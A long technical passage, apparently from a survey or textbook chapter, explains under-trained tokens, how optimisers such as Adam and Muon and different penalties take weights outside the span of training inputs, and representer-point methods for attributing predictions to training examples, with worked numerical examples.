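Such tokens exist because developers usually build the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, before training the model and often from different text. A username that appeared often on one web forum may get its own token but hardly appear in the model's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) is named after " SolidGoldMagikarp", a notorious token of this kind, and presents ways to find others from a model's weights.

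Land and Bartolo's method treats input and output embeddings differently. Weight decay shrinks the input embeddings of unseen tokens, so an unusually short one suggests that its token was not seen in training. The output embeddings are the rows of the last layer, which scores each token by multiplying its row by a hidden vector h. With the standard loss, the error signal for a token that is not the correct next one equals the probability the model gave it. This probability is always positive, so every training step subtracts a small multiple of h from an unseen token's row. The rows of unseen tokens therefore drift in a similar direction, and Land and Bartolo look for rows that point the same way as those of known unused tokens.

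In models that use one table for both purposes, the same drift also moves an unseen token's input embedding.

Differences in weight decay between models provide a natural check on this account:

- OLMo v1 applied no decay to its embeddings, and its unseen tokens did not have vectors near zero.
- OLMo v1.7 did apply decay, and they did.
- GPT-NeoX and Pythia applied decay only to weights in use at a given step, which left unseen tokens with short but nonzero vectors.

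OLMo's developers also supplied counts of how often each token occurred in training, and these correlated strongly with the embedding measures.

Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts that asked the model to repeat each token. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary was confirmed as under-trained. GPT-J, which reused an older model's tokenizer, had 200 confirmed tokens out of 999 tested. GPT-NeoX had 10 out of 993, probably in part because its tokenizer was built from the same data the model was trained on.

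The problem has persisted in newer models. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, reports that when GPT-5 was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a word in Malayalam. Finke also examined the input embeddings of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and found about 936 tokens with very short vectors. Most were reserved tokens or bytes that do not occur in valid text, so they had probably never appeared in training. However, many strange tokens in gpt-oss, such as phrases from gambling websites, had unusually long vectors. A long vector doesn't show that the model learned the token well. A short vector is evidence that the token was absent from training, provided that the model has separate input and output tables and applies weight decay to unused rows.

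*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader test, in which a token fails if the model cannot repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this test, 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary failed, as did 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only about 0.4% of Llama 3 8B's vocabulary as undertrained, so most of the new failures probably have causes other than absence from training. *GlitchPatch* replaces each faulty token with a sequence of working tokens that spell the same text, which repaired 85.10% of the failures across ten models without changing any weights. For a token absent from training, this replaces an input outside the span of the training inputs with several inside it.

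### New responses inside the span

If a new input is a linear combination of training inputs, a linear model's output on it is the same combination of its outputs on those inputs. For the new input x₂ − x₁, the output of a model trained from zero is its output on x₂ minus its output on x₁. In the example, that is 3 − 1 = 2.

A nonlinear network does not have to follow this rule. For example, it may contain a ReLU neuron with initial weights (−1, 0.5, 0), which lie in the span of x₁ and x₂. The neuron's inner product is −1 with x₁ and −0.5 with x₂, so it outputs zero on both. Its error signal is also zero on both, so training never changes its weights. But its inner product with x₂ − x₁ = (0, 1, 0) is 0.5, so it is active on that input. The network's output there therefore depends on untrained weights, even though the input lies in the span of the training inputs.

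The same neuron's output is one entry of the second layer's input, and that entry was zero for both training examples. The new input makes it 0.5, which puts the second layer's input outside the span of its training inputs. The second layer's weight on that entry is also still at its initial value. Each layer therefore needs its own check of whether its input is in-span.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, measured something close to this in trained image classifiers. They rotated digits and added noise to photographs, then checked how much of each layer's input lay along the main directions of that layer's weights. In the later layers, this share fell as the images became less familiar, and the layers' responses weakened. The biases then dominated the output. Across eight data sets, predictions on unfamiliar inputs moved towards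 a constant, close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the overall frequencies of the classes. A layer with a bias responds to an off-span input in this way when little remains of its initial weights.

Adversarial inputs were an exception to this pattern, and off-span directions do not explain all of them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found adversarial examples on the surface where the data lie. Melamed and colleagues also tested a three-layer network against attacks confined to the data subspace. Smaller initial weights made the network more robust to off-span attacks but had almost no effect on its robustness to attacks inside the subspace.

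Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can depend arbitrarily on the order of the training examples as well as on the initial weights. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compares networks that differ only in their random initial weights or in the order of their training examples. Neither factor affected accuracy on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data either one commonly changed accuracy by at least 10%, and by more than 90% in the most extreme case. The order of the examples mattered about as much as the initial weights.

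## Training choices that take weights out of the span

The induction over training steps assumes that every update is a combination of gradients, but many optimisers change the gradient before applying it. Multiplying the whole gradient by one number keeps the update in the span of the inputs, but rescaling each entry separately usually does not.

### Adam

Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. Each step moves the weight against the first average divided by the square root of the second. At the first step these averages are simply g and g², once Adam has corrected them for starting at zero. With learning rate η, the step is therefore

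−η · g/√(g²) = −η · sign(g)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the only training input is (2, 1), its target is 3, and the weights start at zero. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is −3 · (2, 1) = (−6, −3). On the first step, gradient descent moves the weights along (2, 1), while Adam moves both weights by η, along (1, 1). Every later gradient is also a multiple of (2, 1), so the first weight's gradient is always twice the second's. Adam's division cancels this factor of two, so its two weights stay equal. Adam fits the example with weights (1, 1), and gradient descent fits it with (1.2, 0.6).

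The difference between these solutions, (−0.2, 0.4), is the off-span part of Adam's weights. It changes the output for the new input (−1, 2), which is orthogonal to the training input. Gradient descent's weights give 0 for this input, while Adam's weights give 1. The formula for plain gradients cannot account for Adam's output of 1, because the initial weights were zero and the training example contributes nothing when its inner product with the new input is zero.

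The weights can still be written as an exact sum over training inputs, but Adam rescales the entries of each input. The scales at each step depend on all the gradients so far, so an example's term depends on which examples came before it.

Wilson and colleagues prove a more general result for squared error. Let X be the matrix of training inputs and y the vector of labels, each 1 or −1. If some multiple of sign(Xᵀy) fits every example, then Adam and the related methods AdaGrad and RMSProp converge to it when the weights start at zero.

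"The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning" constructs a problem on which Adam fails. The first feature of each input is its label, and the next two features are always 1. Each example also has features that no other example shares, one if its label is 1 and five if its label is −1. When most labels are positive, Adam gives each of the first three features a weight of 0.25. A new positive example then scores 0.75 and a new negative one scores −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, so Adam's solution labels every new example positive.

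The minimum-norm solution makes no errors. Its weight on a constant feature is the sum of all the coefficients, which is small because the coefficients of positive and negative examples nearly cancel. With 60 positive and 40 negative examples, each constant feature gets a weight of about 0.01 and the label feature gets 0.97.

*On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) describes a different construction, which favours adaptive methods. On this data, gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution but predicts only the positive class, while adaptive methods reach other solutions and usually classify new examples more accurately. Whether leaving the span helps or hurts accuracy therefore depends on the data.

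Adam can also take weights out of the span in classification. When a linear model can separate two classes perfectly, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so only their direction converges. Gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin for a given length of the weight vector, and that direction is a weighted sum of training inputs. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam instead maximises the margin for a given size of the largest single weight. For one positive example at (2, 1), gradient descent's direction is (2, 1) and Adam's is (1, 1), as in the regression example.

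That result is for gradients computed on the full data set. In experiments with one example per step, *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) found that Adam settled on a different direction, closer to gradient descent's. The paper also proves that on one structured class of data, Adam with single examples reaches exactly gradient descent's direction. For example, if every entry of the inputs is 1 or −1, the gradient on one example has entries of equal size, so the average squared gradient is the same for every weight. Adam then divides the whole step by one number, which keeps the step in the span. A gradient averaged over several examples generally has entries of different sizes, so Adam's step can leave the span.

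### Muon

Muon, an optimiser that has attracted much interest for training language models, transforms a layer's gradient matrix as a whole. The singular value decomposition of this matrix is G = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon replaces G with UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength.

This keeps the rows of the update in the span of the layer's inputs. The new matrix can be written as

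UVᵀ = MG, where M = (GGᵀ)^(−1/2)

with a pseudo-inverse if GGᵀ has no inverse. Each row of MG is a weighted sum of the rows of G, which are already weighted sums of inputs. Momentum doesn't change this, because it only averages gradients before Muon processes them.

Muon changes the coefficients. If G is the sum of the outer products δᵢxᵢᵀ, then MG is the sum of (Mδᵢ)xᵢᵀ, so Mδᵢ replaces the error signal δᵢ as the coefficient of xᵢ. Suppose a batch has inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with error signals (3, 0) and (0, 1). Gradient descent gives the first input a coefficient three times as large as the second's, but Muon gives them coefficients of equal size. M depends on every example in the batch, so an example's coefficient no longer depends only on its own error signal.

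In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of a polynomial. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, give the usual one, which after scaling G computes

3.4445·G − 4.7750·GGᵀG + 2.0315·(GGᵀ)²G

Each term is a matrix multiplied by G, so the approximation keeps the rows in the span as well.

In linear regression starting from zero weights, Muon reaches the same minimum-norm solution as gradient descent, as long as its learning rate shrinks enough for it to settle on an exact fit. This is because only one weight matrix fits the data exactly and has all its rows in the span of the training inputs.

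*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026), a paper that an AI system wrote almost entirely, gives a condition under which a modified version of Muon moves among exact solutions towards one with equal singular values. This version takes its direction from the weights instead of the gradient, then projects the step onto the set of exact solutions. The paper appears to reach a different conclusion from the one here, but Muon itself cannot take those steps in this problem because they are orthogonal to every training input.

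The claim about rows is weaker when each input is itself a matrix. Wu and colleagues study models that output the sum of the entrywise products of a weight matrix W and an input matrix. For a single positive input with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, the weights approach a multiple of that input under gradient descent. Under Muon with an exact UVᵀ, they approach a multiple of the identity matrix, consistent with what *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) established for multiclass classification. The rows of the identity matrix lie in the span of the input's rows, but the identity is not a multiple of the input.

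Wu and colleagues also prove that the practical version of Muon eventually approaches gradient descent's direction. This version divides the gradient by its norm plus a small constant, 10⁻⁷ by default. Once the gradient is much smaller than this constant, the divisor is almost the same at every step, and the polynomial is nearly linear. Ordinary training is unlikely to reach this point, because the theorem requires a learning rate below about 10⁻⁹ for inputs of length 1 and the default settings without momentum.

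### Weight decay and the initial weights

Under gradient descent, weight decay multiplies the off-span part of the initial weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, and the loss gradient adds nothing back to it. With Adam, the effect depends on how the decay is applied. For example, suppose a weight starts at 0.5 on a feature that is zero in every training input, and the learning rate is 0.001. If the penalty is part of the loss, the weight's only gradient is λ times its own value. Adam divides this gradient by its typical size, which cancels λ, and the weight loses most of its value in roughly 500 steps. AdamW, a common variant, applies the decay separately from this division. With λ = 0.1, the same weight then loses only about 5% in 500 steps.

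If the penalty is part of the loss, even Adam's weights lie in the span at a stationary point, because the stationarity condition doesn't depend on how training got there. In the example with input (2, 1), a weak penalty would slowly pull Adam's weights from (1, 1) towards (1.2, 0.6). AdamW applies its decay separately from the gradient, so its final weights need not satisfy the stationarity condition.

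### Penalties other than the squared norm

The stationary-point argument works for any differentiable penalty R(w), but its conclusion is about the gradient of R. Suppose training minimises the average loss on n examples plus λR(w), and let ℓ′ᵢ be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the model's output. At a stationary point,

∇R(w) = −(1/λn)(ℓ′₁x₁ + ℓ′₂x₂ + … + ℓ′_nx_n)

So ∇R(w) always lies in the span. When R is half the squared norm, ∇R(w) is w, so w is in the span. Other increasing functions of the norm have a gradient that points along w, which also puts w in the span. The converse by Argyriou and colleagues implies that no other penalty guarantees that w lies in the span for every data set.

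Some penalties, such as the sum of absolute values, have corners where the gradient does not exist. That sum has a corner wherever a weight is zero. At a corner, a subgradient replaces the gradient. It is the slope of any line that touches the penalty function there and never rises above it. At the best solution, some subgradient of the penalty lies in the span of the training inputs. The following solutions fit the input (2, 1) and target 3 in the limit of a very weak penalty.

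| Penalty | Weights | Vector in the span |
|---|---|---|
| Half the sum of squares | (1.2, 0.6) | (1.2, 0.6) |
| A quarter of the sum of fourth powers | (1.07, 0.85) | (1.24, 0.62) |
| Sum of absolute values | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Largest absolute value | (1, 1) | (0.67, 0.33) |

Every vector in the last column is a multiple of (2, 1), but the weights are a multiple of (2, 1) only in the first row. The last row gives the same weights as Adam.

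### High-dimensional representers

The L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, is a common penalty in models with more features than examples. For such models, Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-Dimensional Models*, recover a sum over training examples, which they call high-dimensional representers.

For the L1 norm, the subgradient v has an entry of 1 or −1 wherever the weight is nonzero, matching its sign. Multiplying each entry of v by the absolute value of the corresponding weight therefore gives back w. Since v is a sum of training inputs with coefficients cᵢ = −ℓ′ᵢ/(λn), the prediction on a new input x′ is the sum over examples of

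cᵢ · (|w₁|xᵢ₁x′₁ + |w₂|xᵢ₂x′₂ + … + |w_d|xᵢ_dx′_d)

The coefficients have the same form as with a squared-norm penalty, but the similarity now scales each feature's contribution by the size of its learned weight, so features with zero weight have no effect on it.

In the table's L1 solution, (1.5, 0), the training example has a coefficient of 0.5. Its weighted similarity to the new input (−1, 2) is 1.5 · 2 · (−1) = −3, so it contributes −1.5, which is the whole prediction. The ordinary inner product of the two inputs is zero. However, the weighted similarity depends on the final weights. If removing an example changes which features have nonzero weights, it also changes every other example's similarity.

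Tsai and colleagues tested the method on three classifiers trained with an L1 penalty. One sorted newsgroup posts using 1,355,191 features, one distinguished handwritten 4s from 9s, and one sorted news articles. For each test input, the researchers removed the 1% to 5% of training examples with the largest positive contributions, retrained the model and measured the change in that input's score. They compared their method with ordinary inner products and with influence functions, which use derivatives at the trained weights to estimate the effect of removing an example.

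| Method | Newsgroup posts | Handwritten digits | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional representers | −3.73 | −1.00 | −3.21 |
| Ordinary inner products | −2.47 | −0.58 | −2.78 |
| Influence functions | −2.58 | −0.53 | −2.65 |
| Random removal | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A larger drop means the removed examples supported the prediction more strongly. The new method did best on all three data sets, and also when the researchers removed the examples with the most negative contributions. It was about 25 to 44 times faster than influence functions. But 1% to 5% of the newsgroup data is about 180 to 900 posts, so the test measures the effect of large groups, not single posts.

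The second main case is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours matrices with few independent directions. Recommender systems use such matrices to predict ratings, with one row per user and one column per item. Here the theorem gives two different sums for the same prediction, one crediting only other users' ratings of the same item and the other crediting only the same user's ratings of other items. Both sums equal the prediction exactly, so an exact sum does not establish which ratings deserve the credit.

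Tsai and colleagues combine the two lists for their experiments. On MovieLens-1M, a set of about a million film ratings, removing the 10 to 50 highest-ranked ratings lowered a standard model's predictions by an average of 0.196 on a scale from −1 to 1. The drop was 0.101 when a fast version of influence functions ranked the ratings. The model had no nuclear-norm penalty, so the theorem did not strictly apply, but the researchers assumed that the model's limited number of independent directions acted as a penalty. They found that TracIn, which adds up similar terms from several points in training, did better than their own method on this kind of model.

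They also explain one user's predicted rating of 3.89 out of 5 for *Star Trek VI*. The largest positive terms come from the user's ratings of 5 for *Independence Day* and *Star Trek IV*, and the largest negative term comes from a rating of 3 for *Men in Black*. Most of the listed films are science fiction, although the model had no information about titles or genres. The second-largest negative term, however, comes from *Diabolique*, a thriller.

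### A problem that rewards leaving the span

Warmuth and colleagues give an example in which staying in the span makes learning very slow. The inputs are the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s whose rows are all orthogonal. The smallest useful case has four rows:

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1)

Each row's label is one of its entries, here the second. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent on the first three rows reaches (0.25, 0.75, −0.25, 0.25). These weights fit all three labels and are largest on the correct feature, but the prediction for the fourth row is 0 because that row is orthogonal to the other three. The correct label is −1, so the squared error is 1.

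If the model has seen k of the d rows, the same thing happens on each of the d − k unseen rows, so the average squared error over all rows is at least 1 − k/d.

Warmuth and colleagues extend this bound to networks of any depth, with any differentiable functions between layers. They flip the sign of each row and its label at random, so that the labels alone have no pattern. The proof relies on rotation invariance, meaning that predictions stay the same when all the training and test inputs are rotated in the same way. A rotation can align each Hadamard row with its own coordinate axis, so the labels on some axes give no information about the labels on others.

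A network is rotation invariant under four conditions:

- Every input feature connects to every neuron in the first layer.
- The first layer's weights start at zero, or come from a random distribution that rotation does not change, such as independent Gaussians with equal variance.
- Gradient descent updates the first layer.
- Updates to later layers depend on the inputs only through the first layer's outputs.

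The second condition rules out initial weights that already encode the answer. If every first-layer neuron started with weight 1 on the correct feature and 0 elsewhere, the network could solve the problem without any examples. Adam breaks the third condition because it divides each coordinate of the update by a separate scaling factor.

Training a linear model by gradient descent on u, where each weight is w_j = u_j², can take the weights out of the span of the training inputs. Each weight changes in proportion to its own size as well as its gradient, so large weights change faster. *Winnowing with Gradient Descent* (Amid and Warmuth, 2020) shows that in the limit of very small steps, the logarithm of each weight changes in proportion to its gradient. The change in log w therefore stays in the span of the inputs, but w itself generally does not.

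In the four-row example, suppose the weights start at 0.25 each and the steps are very small. As the model trains on the first three rows, the logarithms of the weights move apart and the second weight becomes the largest. When it reaches 0.96, the others are about 0.06, 0.00 and 0.06, and the prediction for the unseen fourth row is about −0.84. With further training, the prediction approaches the correct value of −1.

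For large d, Warmuth and colleagues give an expected loss of about (log d)/k for this network. With d = 1,024 and k = 512, the two formulas give

1 − 512/1,024 = 0.5 and (log 1,024)/512 ≈ 0.014

A rotation-invariant network has seen half the rows and still has at least half the error it would have by always predicting zero.

This comparison overstates the proven gap because the two results use different inputs. The bound for squared weights requires inputs between 0 and 1, and includes a constant that the short formula omits. Amid and Warmuth's simplest guarantee implies an average loss of about 3(log d)/k, or 0.04. For inputs and labels of 0 and 1, the lower bound for rotation-invariant networks is (1/4)(1 − k/(d − 1)), or about 0.125, so the proven gap is roughly threefold instead of 37-fold. But in experiments on inputs of 1 and −1, the squared-weight network's loss fell exponentially,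 while an ordinary linear neuron's fell only linearly with the number of examples.

Both the squares and the missing connections matter. When Amid and Warmuth added all the missing connections from the inputs to the hidden neurons, with initial weights of zero, the loss again fell only linearly.

Orthogonal inputs are an extreme case, but random Gaussian inputs also produce a disadvantage. Their lower bound is (1 − k/d)², which is 0.25 when k is half of d. Both bounds reach zero once the model has seen d examples, but noise can preserve a gap after that. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. A fully connected network and a squared-weight version both reached 85% accuracy on the original images. When the researchers doubled the number of features by adding random pixels, the fully connected network was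 less able to ignore them than the squared-weight version.

Randomly sampled labels can have a similar effect. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) studies classifiers trained on classes sampled from the true probabilities rather than on the probabilities themselves. When the target depends on only a few of the d input features, every rotation-invariant method trained on n examples has an expected loss that exceeds the best possible by at least the order of (d − 1)/n.

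## Representer points and explanation through the last layer

A network's last layer may not be a weighted sum of training inputs if the network was trained with Adam or if training stopped before its weights settled. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) therefore refit the last layer with a squared-norm penalty until it reaches a stationary point. Each output of the refitted layer is then a sum of contributions, one from each training example, and the examples with the largest contributions serve as the explanation.

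### The theorem

Most classifiers end in a linear layer that turns a list of learned features into one score per class. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Let fᵢ be the features of training example i and W the weight matrix of the last layer, so that a new input with features f gets the scores Wf. Suppose training minimises the average loss over n examples plus λ‖W‖². Yeh and colleagues prove that at any stationary point

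Wf = α₁(f₁ · f) + α₂(f₂ · f) + … + α_n(f_n · f)

where αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) × ∂Lᵢ/∂(Wfᵢ)

This is the stopping-condition formula for a single layer, with the derivative as the error signal. The 2 appears because the penalty is λ‖W‖² rather than (λ/2)‖W‖². Each αᵢ has one entry per class. The proof only requires the gradient with respect to W to be zero, so the earlier layers can have any form and need no penalty. Other penalties on W would change the similarity, as in the high-dimensional representers of Tsai and colleagues.

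Yeh and colleagues call an example's contribution its representer value. They call examples with positive values excitatory, because similarity to them raises the score, and examples with negative values inhibitory.

With the standard classification loss, the coefficient of example i for class j is

(target − predicted probability of class j)/(2λn)

where the target is 1 if the example has label j and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is therefore positive for examples of class j and negative for all others. Last-layer features often come from a ReLU, so they are never negative, and neither are their inner products. In that case, every example of class j is excitatory for class j and every other example is inhibitory, whatever the new input is. Only the sizes of the contributions depend on the new input.

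### A two-class example

Suppose a network separates cats from dogs with a single score, positive for cats, and its last layer receives two features. There are four training examples and λ = 0.05, so 2λn = 0.4. Training with the logistic loss gives weights of about (1.01, −1.01). The last column of the table gives the contributions for a new image with features (3, 1).

| Training example | Features | Probability of correct class | Coefficient | Contribution |
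|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | (4, 1) | 0.95 | 0.115 | 1.49 |
| Borderline cat | (2, 1) | 0.73 | 0.667 | 4.67 |
| Clear dog | (1, 4) | 0.95 | −0.115 | −0.80 |
| Borderline dog | (1, 2) | 0.73 | −0.667 | −3.33 |

Each coefficient is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class, divided by 0.4, with a minus sign for dogs. Apart from rounding, the contributions add up to the new image's score of 2.02, which corresponds to an 88% probability of a cat. The borderline cat contributes three times as much as the clear cat, although its inner product with the new image is smaller (7 against 13).

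### Refitting a network that is already trained

Someone who wants to explain an existing network could add the penalty and train it again, but the new network might settle at a different stationary point and behave differently. Yeh and colleagues instead keep the earlier layers fixed and refit only W. The targets are the original network's own outputs instead of the training labels. The procedure has three steps:

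1. Start from the original W and minimise the average cross-entropy between the original and refitted probabilities, plus λ‖W‖².
2. Continue with a precise method, such as gradient descent with a line search, until the gradient is almost zero.
3. Compute the coefficients from the remaining errors.

The problem is convex in W, so the refit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A smaller λ makes the refit match the original network more closely but converge more slowly. Yeh and colleagues also provide a loss for matching ReLU outputs, which extends the method to hidden layers.

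The refit matters because the weights equal the sum over training examples only at a stationary point. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* notes that a network's last layer has rarely reached a stationary point when ordinary training ends, so skipping the refit should give poor estimates.

Using the network's outputs as targets also changes what the coefficients measure. If the original network gives example i a probability q for class j, and the refitted layer gives it p, the coefficient is (q − p)/(2λn). The example's label now affects the coefficient only through what the original network learned from it. The penalty tends to make the refitted layer less confident, so an example will usually be excitatory for the class the original network puts it in, even if its label is different.

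*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) raises a further limitation, that it is unclear how representer points would explain the loss on a test example. The scores are sums over training examples, but the loss is a nonlinear function of the scores, so it does not split into a sum in the same way.

### The 2018 experiments

Yeh and colleagues first checked that the refitted layer reproduces the original network's outputs. They refitted the last layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.001, which took less than a minute. The correlation between the original and reconstructed probabilities was almost 1 on both training and test images. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The check covers only the outputs, which many other sets of coefficients could reproduce equally well.

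The second experiment, on finding wrong labels, used logistic regression to separate automobiles from horses in CIFAR-10. The researchers flipped 40% of the training labels, which reduced test accuracy to 0.55. A simulated user inspected training images in order of the absolute value of their coefficients, corrected wrong labels and retrained the model. Over five random splits, this order found as many wrong labels as ranking by influence functions, and the retrained models were more accurate. Both rankings did better than inspecting images in random order.

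This ranking uses only the coefficients and no test image. Each coefficient is proportional to the model's error on that training example, so the user was in effect inspecting the worst-fitted images first. The experiment supports using the coefficients to find bad labels, but it does not test whether the contributions explain individual predictions.

In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) tested deep networks and did not find the same result. They ranked training images by the total size of their contributions over many test images. Representer points scored 0.50 on MNIST and 0.53 on CIFAR-10, where a random order would score 0.5. This may be because a deep network can fit wrong labels as well as correct ones, so a mislabelled image no longer has an unusually large error.

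Yeh and colleagues also refitted a ResNet-50 network that identified animals in photographs with over 90% accuracy. It misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory examples for "antelope". All four showed antelopes, but some had labels such as "zebra" or "elephant" because a larger animal was also present. Yeh and colleagues concluded that such labels had trained the network to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear beside other large objects. They suggested allowing several labels per image or removing the confusing images.

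This explanation is plausible, and it identified a real flaw in the data. Correcting the four labels and retraining would test whether they caused the mistakes. A second useful check would be whether the same four images are among the most inhibitory for the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly. If they are, their inhibitory effect is common to the antelope class in general and does not explain why the network misclassified these 12 images.

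On CIFAR-10, representer points took an average of 0.10 seconds to compute the contributions of all training examples to one test prediction, after a one-time refit of 7.09 seconds. Influence functions took 267 seconds per test image. On the animal photographs, representer points took 0.19 seconds after a refit of 12.41 seconds, and influence functions took 173 seconds. These timings are for 2018 implementations, and researchers have since developed much faster approximations to influence functions. On newer hardware, Yolcu and colleagues measured 785 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for the older approximation, even when they restricted it to the last layer, and 0.003 seconds for representer points.

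The influence functions computed in 2018 also had numerical problems, giving every training example a value of exactly zero for over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Influence functions measure changes in the loss, which is almost flat when a network is very confident. Representer values do not vanish in this way because they measure contributions to the score.

### The same ranking for a whole class

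In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) identify two problems with the method. The first is that the coefficients depend on λ and describe the refitted layer, which can disagree with the original. For one CIFAR-10 test image, a different training image ranks first at each of λ = 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.01, and nothing in the original network determines which λ is correct.

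The second problem is that test inputs assigned to the same class often get the same list. Four CIFAR-10 images from one class had the same top three training images in the same order. Two unrelated positive film reviews also shared their top three training reviews, the first of which discussed a novel by Tim Krabbé.

This happens because a contribution is a coefficient times a similarity, and the coefficients usually vary far more than the similarities. A well-trained network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1 on most of its training examples. If that probability is 0.9999 for one example and 0.5 for another, their errors differ by a factor of 5,000. Members of a class usually have similar features by the last layer, so a new input has a fairly similar inner product with all of them. The few examples with large errors therefore rank highest for almost any input of that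 class. Refitting to the network's own outputs doesn't remove the problem, because the gap between two probabilities is also tiny when both are close to 1.

In the cats-and-dogs example, this effect is so strong that the borderline cat contributes more than the clear cat to the score of every new image with nonnegative features. Even when the new image is an exact copy of the clear cat, the borderline cat contributes 6.00 and the clear cat contributes 1.95. Raising λ to 5 makes the model's predictions so uncertain that all four errors are close to 0.5. The clear cat then ranks first because its feature vector is longer, but the ranking is still the same for copies of both cats.

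*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) reports a similar dependence on λ in separate experiments, which used representer points to identify which sources of training data had affected a prediction. With λ = 0.003, representer points did better than the paper's own method on handwritten characters, did worse on ImageNet photographs, and failed on both CIFAR-10 tasks. The paper attributes such failures to small values of λ, which tend to give an example's coefficient more weight than its similarity to the input.

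Yolcu and colleagues also tested how often the training image with the largest contribution belonged to the class that the network predicted. With representer points, it did for 76% of MNIST test images and 61% of CIFAR-10 test images. With their own method, which replaces the last layer with a support vector machine, it did for 98% and 87%.

In the other test, they added an artificial mark to some training images of one class. They then put the mark on test images from other classes and kept those that the network now assigned to the marked class. A method passed if its top-ranked training image carried the mark. Representer points passed every time on MNIST, the best result of any method. But all the test images had the same predicted class, so a method that ranked the same marked image first for every test image would also have passed every time.

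Large coefficients on hard examples can still be informative when the question is about the model as a whole. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that recognises individual gorillas. The researchers trained a linear probe, a small linear classifier, to predict a gorilla's sex from the network's internal features. They used a norm penalty from the start, so the probe's contributions did not depend on a refit.

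Blackbacks, maturing males that can be hard to tell from adult females, were four times as common among the examples with the largest contributions as in the training set. A researcher can see from this which animals define the boundary between the sexes. However, removing all the images of any one gorilla changed the probe's score on new animals by at most 0.016, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing some of the highest-ranked gorillas improved the score.

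### The local Jacobian expansion

Sui and colleagues propose a different decomposition that needs no penalty. It starts from the original weights of the last layer and assumes that training ended close to a stationary point. For a model with a single score, let w be those weights and w* a nearby set of weights. Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i's loss at w*, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss there. The average gradient at w is close to zero, and a first-order expansion around w* gives

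0 ≈ (1/n)(g₁ + … + g_n) + H(w − w*)

Solving for w gives

w ≈ w* − (1/n)H⁻¹(g₁ + … + g_n)

Each gradient is an error signal times a feature vector, gᵢ = δᵢfᵢ. Taking the inner product with the new input's features f therefore gives

w · f ≈ w* · f − (1/n)[δ₁(f₁ᵀH⁻¹f) + … + δ_n(f_nᵀH⁻¹f)]

Sui and colleagues divide the first term equally among the n examples, so the contribution of example i is

(1/n)(w* · f) − (1/n)δᵢ(fᵢᵀH⁻¹f)

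They obtain w* by taking one step of gradient ascent from w, which slightly raises the loss. They write the final result as a coefficient times the ordinary inner product fᵢ · f. In general, though, H⁻¹ lies between the two feature vectors and can be factored out only if it is a multiple of the identity matrix.

H⁻¹ makes the lists more specific to each input. It shrinks directions in which the loss curves strongly, which tend to include features that many training examples share, and enlarges directions in which those examples differ. The similarities therefore vary more from one new input to another. The error signal still multiplies each term, so a badly fitted example can rank first.

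The contributions sum to the prediction mainly because every training example gets the same share of it, which is a drawback in an account of the prediction. These equal shares add up to w* · f, which is almost the entire score because w* is close to w. The remaining terms, which differ between examples and determine the ranking, add up only to the small difference (w − w*) · f. They are nearly the same as influence functions for the last layer, as Sui and colleagues acknowledge, and the two methods' lists overlapped heavily on CIFAR-10.

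The new method gave different lists for different images of the same class, and the displayed list stayed the same when the ascent step size changed from 0.0005 to 0.01. Sui and colleagues then repeated the search for wrong labels with 20% to 30% of labels flipped. On images of horses and cars, the new method had found about 60 more wrong labels than representer points had after 40% of the training data was inspected, an improvement of 3%. On film reviews, it had found 35 more, an improvement of about 1%. The new method also worked on a credit-risk model made of decision trees, for which the original refit is not possible.

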